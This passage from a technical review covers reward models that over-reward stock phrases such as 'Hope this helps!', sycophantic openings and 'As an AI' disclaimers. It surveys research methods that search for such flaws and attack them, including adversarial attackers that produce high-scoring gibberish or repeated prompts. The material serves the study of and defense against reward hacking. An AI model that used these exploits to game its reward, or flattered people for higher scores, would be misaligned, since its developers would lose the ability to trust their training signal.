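$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}_1(\mathrm{Re}_0(y))\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}_0(y)\big)$$

and for an answer that lacks it,

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}_1(y)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}_0(\mathrm{Re}_1(y))\big)$$

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect reward. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to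 start with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct uplift of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the share of misspelt words rose, while RATE's stayed near zero.

A second example is closer to stock phrases. An assistant had asked a user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained the service instead of asking about it. ArmoRM's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite, meant to remove the positive tone, kept the explanation and scored 0.094, so more than half of the apparent reward for a positive tone came from the explanation.

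Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the attribute's own effect. The first assumption can easily fail for warm or polite language. If the rewriter pads an answer when adding warmth and trims it when removing warmth, the errors are opposite, and rewriting twice won't cancel them. Comparing the lengths of the two rewrites would expose this problem.

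Adding a phrase and removing it can also have different effects on reward. The increase from adding the phrase to answers that lack it indicates how much reward the policy could still gain by using it more. The decrease from removing the phrase from answers that have it indicates how much reward the policy already gets from using it. Answers with the phrase may differ in kind from those without it, so a tester should report both estimates.

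On several leading reward models, comparing long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, at least in these models. They spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Inserting a fixed phrase directly costs even less and introduces no rewriting errors that need to be cancelled.

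### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to compare reward models' preferences with people's. They studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o produced pairs of answers to 100 questions, and three people voted on each pair. Four reward models trained on the same preference data then scored the pairs. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. The *miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people disagree.

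The longer answer won 60.1% of the pairs according to the reward models and 33.7% according to people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Because 47.5% is slightly below half, a tester who looked only at the reward models' scores would have seen no problem. Scores like these wouldn't by themselves make a phrase spread, but they would discourage it far too little. The reward models favored lists most, at 89.5%, but people liked lists about as much, so the high figure doesn't indicate a flaw.

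Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that is noise in the votes, since individual voters often disagreed with each other. Because the questions on vagueness required expert knowledge, the researchers, who knew what the study was about, cast those votes themselves.

The training data partly explains why reward models favour jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. That slight lead is enough to teach a reward model the preference, and it may have arisen because knowledgeable answers use more technical terms. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of jargon, they found that people disliked it.

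Sycophancy is the closest of the five features to a stock phrase. The study's example of a sycophantic answer opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The reward models favoured such answers somewhat less often than people did. But the language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

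$J(A)$ may therefore be unreliable. If the judge overvalues the same phrase as the reward model, the test won't flag it, even though readers don't want it. In the study of formatting by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored affirmative answers, which suggests the same risk. A tester who relies on an AI judge should have people vote on a sample of the pairs, particularly for phrases that express flattery or agreement.

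### A prefix that nearly always wins

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) show that a phrase can win almost every matched pair and still change few rankings. They added short sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of answers. They trained their reward models on public preference data, including Reddit posts in which upvotes indicate the better reply.

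One measure, auto-influence, compares copies of the same answer with different prefixes to see which the reward model scores higher. With a reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum, the version starting with "I am a woman." beat the version with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and "I am a man." beat no prefix 93.0% of the time. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any personal opening. Comparing the two prefixes directly controls for this. The "woman" version won 90.5% of those pairs, so the particular word clearly matters too.

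The other measure, cross-influence, is the change in accuracy when a prefix is added to only the better or only the worse of two different answers. Without prefixes, the reward model picked the better answer 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to only the better answer raised accuracy by nine. Adding "I am a man." to the worse answer lowered accuracy by less than four points, even though the reward model had preferred that prefix to no prefix in 93% of matched pairs.

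If the response with the phrase wins most matched pairs, the uplift is consistent, but it may still be small, because a small uplift can decide nearly every pair when nothing else differs. The number of rankings the phrase changes depends on the size of the uplift relative to real differences in quality. A tester should therefore report both the mean uplift and the share of rankings that the phrase reverses.

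The same prefix can also have opposite effects in different reward models. On Anthropic's preference data, where AI models wrote the answers, reward models tended to score answers without a prefix higher. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding introduction seems out of place there. Before training on preferences, the base models favored different prefixes, and after training on the Reddit data they mostly favored the same ones, which suggests that these preferences come mainly from the data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also compares reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different base models. Because a prefix's effect can vary between reward models, a tester has to probe the exact one that will train the policy. The figures from Kumar and colleagues may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because theirs read both answers at once instead of scoring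 each one alone.

### Whether the policy will use the phrase

A policy may never write a phrase, even if the phrase's uplift is large. Wang and colleagues note that some of the text their reward model scores highly may be very far from anything the reference model produces, so the policy may never learn it. Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behaviour of a policy trained with that model.

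The tester can roughly forecast how often a trained model will use the phrase by combining the uplift with the phrase's frequency in the reference model's answers. "Hope this helps!" ended none of the Python answers in the original sample, but suppose its true rate is 1 in 10,000. With an uplift of 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy would use it in about 45% of answers. A short training run might never reach that share, and the forecast assumes that answers with the phrase are otherwise as good as answers without it. Wang and colleagues recommend recording such weaknesses even when the policy shows no sign of them, because it is hard to predict whether or when optimisation will bring them out.

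## Searching a reward model for phrases nobody suspected

A counterfactual pair can only test a phrase somebody has thought of. Phrase counts can reveal others, but only once a policy has begun to overuse them. A developer who wants to check a reward model before training a policy against it has to search the reward model itself for phrases it scores too highly. Some searches need only the model's scores, while others need its weights.

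### Scoring every one-word answer

For one-word answers, a tester can try every token in a reward model's vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, scoring each token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji.

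Two reward models from the same developer produced different rankings. In the one built on Gemma 2, the top answers included "LOVE" at 4.56, "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first at 3.36. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly violent words and slurs in the Gemma-based model, and mostly code fragments, such as ".assertFalse" at −11.43, in the Llama-based model. Ordinary words for groups of people also scored near the bottom, including "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers in the training data. The lowest-scoring words are useful to a tester because a policy may learn to avoid them even where they are appropriate.

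To compare reward models with people, the team used human rankings of more than 7,000 items from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Five reward models placed "Unconditional love" first, one placed "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM placed the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. Ignoring ties, two reward models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the website's visitors agreed on about 65%. The visitors aren't a representative sample, so their agreement with reward models is only a rough measure of the models' error. The differences between reward models are another reason to probe the exact one that will train the policy.

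Common words also tended to score higher. This held in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever and in seven when it asked for the "worst". The pattern might arise because positive words are more common in English, but after the team controlled for sentiment, it remained in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit the preference from the language models they start from, and that it may contribute to generic chatbot prose. Stock phrases consist of common words, so they might also score higher, although scores for single words are weak evidence about phrases.

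A few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question. A policy can easily exploit a reply that earns reward whatever the question, just as it can exploit "I hope this helps!" A tester could check longer phrases the same way by scoring them on unrelated prompts and keeping those that do well on all of them.

Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical beyond one token. A machine that could score 10,000 short answers a second would get through a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens in 13 seconds, but it would need 19 days for all two-token answers and more than 6,000 years for all three-token answers. A stock phrase like "I hope this helps!" is about five tokens long. The method also treats the token as the whole answer, so it doesn't measure how much adding a phrase raises the score of an ordinary reply.

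A practical compromise is to score only phrases that the reference model already writes. A program could list the model's 5,000 most common openings and closings and insert each into 200 answers that lack it. This would take about a million scores and no rewriting by a language model. The search would miss rare phrases and habits without fixed wording, but it would cover much of what training is likely to amplify.

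With access to the weights, a tester can search for longer strings without trying them all. Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers devised to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of fixed length and uses the gradient of the reward to estimate which token swaps would raise the score. It then tries promising swaps and repeats from the new string. On the Gemma-based model, the search produced "LOVE" with bold markers, which scored 9.05, about twice as much as the bare word.

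A longer search for the question "What is the best thing ever?" found a string that scored 9.68 and ended "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A policy is unlikely ever to write such a string, but a readable fragment like "Cheers friend!" may be worth testing at the end of normal answers.

### Having a language model propose suspects

Wang and colleagues built a pipeline that searches for descriptions of features, such as "ends with a friendly phrase", instead of exact strings. It needs only the reward model's scores. They wrote 20 topics, generated prompts for each, and sampled answers from six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

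A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores it sees, so high-reward answers appear to be the bad ones. This encourages it to propose unattractive features that earn reward. They also avoid mentioning reward model biases in the prompt, since the language model might otherwise list biases described in its training data.

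The search starts with 64 proposed features per topic. A rewriting model adds each feature to a small batch of answers, and the pipeline measures the mean uplift and the judge's win rate. It discards up to 40% of the features for low uplift and up to 30% for a high win rate. It then keeps the remaining features closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of features for which no other feature has both a higher uplift and a lower win rate.

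For example, suppose feature A has an uplift of 1.0 and a win rate of 0.40, B has 0.5 and 0.10, and C has 0.4 and 0.30. A and B are on the frontier because A has the highest uplift and B has the lowest win rate. C is not, because B has both a higher uplift and a lower win rate.

A language model wrote four variations on each surviving feature, and the cycle repeated. The pipeline tested 320 features per topic over five rounds. Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriting models and removed duplicates and harmless features by hand.

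They applied the pipeline to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that scored "Hope this helps!" in the earlier test. The pipeline produced 17 candidates, all from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, the results for ten of the 17 replicated with both the reward model and the judge. The table shows the candidates closest to stock phrases and the triple spaces. The ranges cover the three rewriting models.

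| Candidate | Topic | Mean uplift | Judge's win rate | Held up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | Both |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Both |
| Claims to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Both |
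| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | Political opinions | 1.71 to 3.08 | 0.33 to 0.59 | Reward model only |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.50 | Reward model only |

The "As an AI" opening is the clearest stock phrase among the ten. Its average uplift of about 1.3 implies that 78% of annotators would prefer the answer with the opening, but the judge preferred it only 39% of the time, which gives an excess uplift of about 1.7. The suggestion to see a mental health professional resembles the reassurance that Anthropic's early models added to their replies. One example answer refused to confirm a theory about aircraft trails, gave that advice, and said nothing else. The same advice could help someone in distress, so this finding applies only to the topic that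 was searched.

The final test requires results from only two of the three rewriting models to agree, so the third can differ. One of the ten, encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to document evidence, slightly lowered the reward with one rewriter. With another rewriter, the judge preferred the version that included it.

The pipeline also discards overvalued phrases if the judge doesn't rate answers worse for containing them. "Hope this helps!" reached the final 17 because it had seemed to make answers worse in the validation round. A tester looking for phrase gaming could instead keep features with a high excess uplift, whatever the judge's win rate.

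### How the search reached triple spaces

The language model proposed typos as a feature because one of the sampled answers happened to contain one. The table shows how the search went from that idea to triple spaces.

| Step | Feature | Mean uplift | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
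| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features with a positive uplift would have dropped them. They probably survived because their win rates with the judge were so low. A feature with a win rate of 0.00 is on the frontier unless another feature has the same win rate and a higher uplift. The next variation raised the reward. Triple spaces did better in the final test than in the table, with an uplift of at least 1.00 from every rewriter, which may be because the table's figures come from small training batches.

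The search might never have found the bias without that typo. Wang and colleagues compared ways of dividing the same 320 proposals. Five rounds with four variations each worked best, three rounds with eight variations came next, and a single large round did worst. They ran each version only once, and just six topics produced features that passed validation, so the ranking is tentative.

### What the pipeline can miss

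To check whether the first step overlooks obvious biases, the team planted some. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of any answer that opened with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", and subtracted the same amount from that answer's score in a copy of the reward model that stood in for the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of an answer's other features. The language model could still name the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

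Detection depended more on how often the feature appeared, and got worse when the feature was very rare or very common. The team made only ten attempts in each setting, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. If the reference model uses a phrase in 1% of its answers, most of the small batches that the language model reads won't contain it. Training could still make that phrase common if its uplift is large. Later rounds of variations may find some rare phrases, as they did with triple spaces, but the planted-bias test didn't cover those rounds.

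The results can also be hard to predict from broad categories. Before the search, Wang and colleagues measured several known formatting biases in the same Skywork model and found that, on a wide mix of prompts, an affirmative tone lowered the reward by 0.48 on average and exclamation marks by 1.02. Yet "Hope this helps!", which is friendly and has an exclamation mark, raised the reward on Python questions. A tester who had checked only for cheerful tone would probably have ruled the phrase out.

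### Steering a policy towards wrongly scored answers

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use reward-guided decoding, which builds an answer one token at a time, to find good answers with low rewards and bad answers with high rewards. They then retrain the reward model on these answers, and they call the whole procedure REFORM. The bad answers with high rewards matter more here, because a policy that games its reward comes to produce more of them.

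To find them, the team first needs a policy that reliably writes bad answers. Training on the preference data with chosen and rejected swapped produces one. At each position in the answer, this policy supplies its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them attached. The procedure then picks the token

$$y_i = \arg\max_{t \in \text{top } k}\big[\,r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(t \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big]$$

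where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $t$ is a candidate token and $\pi^{-}$ is the policy trained on swapped preferences. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how much weight the policy's own probabilities get, which keeps the text readable.

In an invented example, this policy has begun its answer to the question about a firm egg yolk with "Two minutes in boiling water." It gives "Then" a 60% probability of being the next word and "I" a 5% probability. The unfinished answer scores 1.2 with "Then" and 1.4 with "I". If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the totals are 1.15 and 1.10, so the answer continues with "Then". If $\alpha$ is 0.05, they are 1.17 and 1.25, so it continues with "I" and may well become "I hope this helps!"

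Every token comes from the policy's own likely choices, so the results resemble text that a model might produce, unlike the strings from the gradient search. But most reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier experiments in which such scores worked well enough in practice.

The researchers tested the method on reward models they had trained on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. The method found good answers with wrongly low scores more effectively than random edits or a language model working from a list of attributes. The simpler methods did about as well at finding bad answers with wrongly high scores, which is the kind of error behind phrase gaming.

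For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang made variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, since earlier work had suggested that these have the most influence. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy than the originals when a language model padded the answers, repeated harmful phrases in them or misspelt harmful words, though capitalised words were a slight exception. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, retraining lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7% on one (three pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (about nine pairs).

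Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them. To find the phrase responsible, a tester could compare n-gram counts in the steered answers with counts in the same policy's ordinary answers.

### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two answers that a reward model has scored and describe why one scored higher. The paper calls each description a mechanism. The explainer needs no list of attributes in advance.

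Plausible explanations can be wrong, so the method tests each one twice. A rewriting model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. During training, explanations that pass both tests become the chosen examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones. The explainer learns from the reward model's actual scores, and afterwards it can explain new pairs without any rewriting.

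One example question is what people use for entertainment, given the statement that they use FM systems. Adding the words "According to the statement" to a bare answer raised its reward from −1.82 to −0.62. Removing the same words from a fuller answer lowered its reward from 2.27 to 0.86. The phrase adds no information, but each edit changed the reward by more than a point. The first edit also changed "system" to "systems" and added a full stop, which may explain part of the increase.

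The training helped, but many explanations still failed. With a reward model called FsfairX, 48.4% of explanations from the best explainer passed both halves of the test, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. An explanation passes if each reward moves in the right direction by any amount, so an edit that only moved the score up or down at random would pass both halves a quarter of the time. A tester should therefore treat an explanation that passes on one pair as a candidate, and measure its average uplift over many answers.

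*RewardExplainer* groups the explanations from many pairs to describe a reward model's general preferences. For RM-Mistral-7B, 100 pairs yielded 15 such preferences. Some reflect real quality, such as answering the question directly. Others, such as friendly conversational framing, a closing summary of the main point, and an explicit statement of confidence, could encourage stock phrases.

A stricter filter looks for likely biases. It keeps a mechanism only if it passes both halves of the test and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. From 50 pairs, this left six mechanisms:

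- padding the answer with repetition
- using polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding neighbouring topics
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

None of these is a fixed phrase, though several could be expressed as one. The paper illustrates the last by adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast that had no such estimate. The filter is also likely to miss phrases with a small uplift, since they rarely reverse the ranking of two answers. Fifty pairs contain only 100 answers, and a phrase that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them.

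The explanations can also guide retraining. For each reward model, GPT-4o inserted the suspected mechanisms into rejected answers, and a second check confirmed that the chosen answer was still better. The team then fine-tuned the reward model on 528 to 811 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control version received the same total amount of preference data, all of it ordinary. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that measure resistance to superficial features.

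| Reward model and benchmark | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

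On RewardHackBench, the control, ordinary data alone, produced 60% or more of the improvement for every reward model. The targeted pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, except with the Skywork model, which barely improved on either benchmark. In RewardHackBench's style category, probably the closest to stock phrases, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models. They did better on sycophancy, by about six points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. Scores on a general test of judging ability changed by less than two points.

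### Looking inside the reward model

The remaining approach examines the reward model's internal activity. As the model processes an answer, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, in which many patterns overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to express this list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a web address. A tester can estimate a feature's effect by switching it off and recording how the reward changes, without rewriting the answer.

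Researchers trained autoencoders, each with roughly 32,000 features, on six layers of a preference model. The preference model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. Switching off every feature would have been slow, so they used gradients to pick the 300 that seemed to matter most and tested those individually.

Several of the features they found concern stock phrases. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably. One of the features behind this responded to "No problem" only when it followed "Thank you". Phrases such as "I stand corrected" and "You're right" also raised the reward, which gives a policy an incentive to concede a point whether or not the user is right. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward. When the researchers switched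 off one feature for "I don't know", the score of an answer that annotators had chosen rose from 4.79 to 6.02.

Switching off the features usually removed only part of a phrase's effect. For "You're right", removing three features lowered the reward, but not to the level of an answer without the phrase. One likely reason is that an autoencoder can split one pattern across several features, so removing some leaves the rest in place. The preference model was also weak. It was trained on a small part of a noisy dataset, and the assistant in that data probably never says "Thank you. No problem!" The phrase's high score may therefore be unreliable because the text was unfamiliar, and current reward models may not score it as highly.

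Wang and colleagues also tried autoencoders and found their first attempts less fruitful than the language-model search, though they still consider the approach viable. One difficulty may be sorting the features. In the experiment above, most features had little effect on reward, and many of those that did tracked good qualities, such as correct grammar and staying on topic. After an autoencoder shows that a feature raises the reward, someone still has to decide whether it should.

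### Comparing cost, readability and coverage

The searches fail in different places, so a tester with enough time would combine them. The table compares them.

| Search | Access needed | Main cost | What the tester gets | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive scoring | Scores | Computing time, which explodes with length | A complete ranking of tokens | Phrases |
| Gradient search | Weights | Repeated gradient calculations | High-scoring strings, mostly unreadable | Phrases a policy would write |
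| Language-model proposals | Scores | Calls to the judge | Descriptions in plain English | Rare phrases, and phrases the judge doesn't mind |
| Reward-guided decoding | Scores and a policy's token probabilities | Several reward scores for every token | Readable answers with wrong scores | The reason for the wrong score |
| Trained explainer | Scores | A few hours on one GPU, plus rewriting | Descriptions in plain English | Small effects and exact wording |
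| Sparse autoencoder | Weights and activations | Training the autoencoders, then interpretation by hand | Features that a tester can switch off | Patterns split across features |

For phrase gaming, scoring a list of the reference model's own openings and closings is probably the best start, because it takes few resources and returns exact wording. Open-ended searches often find layout patterns rather than phrases. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched one subset of preference data, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting. Patterns proposed by a language model are useful for finding habits without a fixed wording, and their plain descriptions make it easy to write counterfactual pairs. A team that has the weights can use an autoencoder to examine a phrase it already suspects.

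An empty result is hard to interpret with any of these methods. The Skywork search found nothing in 13 of its 20 topics, and Wang and colleagues believe that further biases remain. A tester can learn more from an empty result by planting a phrase, as Wang and colleagues did with "Sure" and "Certainly". The tester could add half a point to the score of every answer that contains a chosen closing line, run the full search, and repeat this with lines that appear in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the reference model's answers. If the search misses the planted line at 1%, it could easily have missed a real phrase that is equally rare and raises the score as much.

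## Training an attacker against the reward model

Fine-tuning a policy for higher scores also tests the reward model for flaws, but the developer may discover serious ones only after the policy has learned to exploit them. To look for them earlier, the developer can train a separate, disposable policy to attack the reward model. The attacker writes whole answers, so it can find flaws that wouldn't appear on any list of phrases. Unlike the steered decoding in REFORM, it also learns from the scores of its earlier attempts.

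An ordinary policy makes a poor attacker because it can also raise its reward by writing better answers. An attacker's training has to favour bad answers that score well, so its designer needs a way to identify bad answers other than the score.

### Adv-RM: a second reward model as a check

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, comes from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ is the second model, and the team rescaled both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward for an answer is

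$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives the reference model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that any answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than any answer above it.

The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. At 10, raising the target's score by a point earns the attacker one point, and lowering the second model's score by a point earns it ten. The attacker therefore mostly searches for answers that the second model scores very low and the target still scores above average. With equal weights, it could succeed with answers that both models score highly but to different degrees. In an experiment, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold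 cut it to zero.

A filter then keeps only the answers that clear the threshold and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the reference model's answers. The filter assumes that strong disagreement between the two reward models indicates poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold reward, a stronger reward model that stands in for true preference. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with gold reward among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning when it is extreme, but it is little help in detecting small flaws in otherwise normal answers.

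An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacker's answer above another answer to the same prompt, but true preference ranks them the other way round. Two similar answers can meet this test by chance, so in the experiments with a gold reward the team added a stricter test, which requires the target's score to be above the reference model's average and the gold reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. The attacker wrote four answers to each test prompt, and the team took the one with the most disagreement. All of these answers passed both tests. Answers from an ordinary policy that had trained for too long passed the first test 7.6% of the time and the stricter one 1.3%.

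The team then attacked three leading reward models. Four people compared about 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher.

| Reward model | Flaw that the attacker found | Adv-RM | Over-optimised policy | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
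| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. AI judges were less dependable than people at confirming the attacks. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% of those on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks can fool AI judges too.

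### Retraining on the attacks

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues use each successful attack as the rejected answer in a new preference pair. The chosen answer comes from the reference model and has an above-average score from the target reward model. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the attacks succeed so reliably. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them.

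Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward, peak quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The repair is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when quality has peaked. The RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the improvement.

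The whole procedure used 672 GPU hours, three times the 224 hours of conventional training. Each round used as many GPU hours as a conventional run, with 192 for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model.

### TOMPA: gibberish with record scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOMPA, an attack that works without a second reward model. A fixed table replaces every token the attacker writes with another token before the reward model sees the text, so a fluent sentence becomes nonsense. The attacker trains with GRPO on the score of the scrambled text, with no KL penalty, and gradually learns which tokens turn into high-scoring nonsense. Because the table destroys the meaning of whatever the attacker writes, the method needs no separate measure of quality.

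The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues found that "Hope this helps!" raised scores. The team tried two replacement tables and scored eight answers to each of 100 prompts.

| Text | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attack, first table | 33.6 | 97.6% |
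| Attack, second table | 43.8 | 100% |

The attacker found particular patterns that this reward model scores extremely highly. Gibberish in general doesn't score well, as the low score for random tokens shows. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's answer, which repeats programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Both tables also worked against a related reward model built on Qwen, averaging 16.9 and 14.8 compared with 8.1 for GPT-5.

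### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker, the hacker, together with a detector, the auditor. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker maximises

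$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The logarithm is close to zero when the auditor rates an answer as genuine and strongly negative when it rates it as a likely exploit, so the hacker has to produce high-scoring answers that also escape detection. The KL penalty keeps the hacker's text plausible. Training alternates between the two models, and the auditor also trains on stored attacks that it missed earlier.

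The auditor's examples of good answers are chosen responses from the preference data, which the team also checked against a task-specific measure. Its examples of exploits are hacker answers with a high value of $S = (1-C)\,G$. $G$ is the amount by which the hacker's score exceeds the chosen answer's, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. If the chosen and rejected answers score 2 and 1 and the hacker's answer scores 4, $G$ is 2. $C$ compares directions inside the reward model, and is close to 1 if the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the chosen one does. With $G$ at 2, $S$ is 1.8 when $C$ is 0.1 and 0.2 when $C$ is 0.9.

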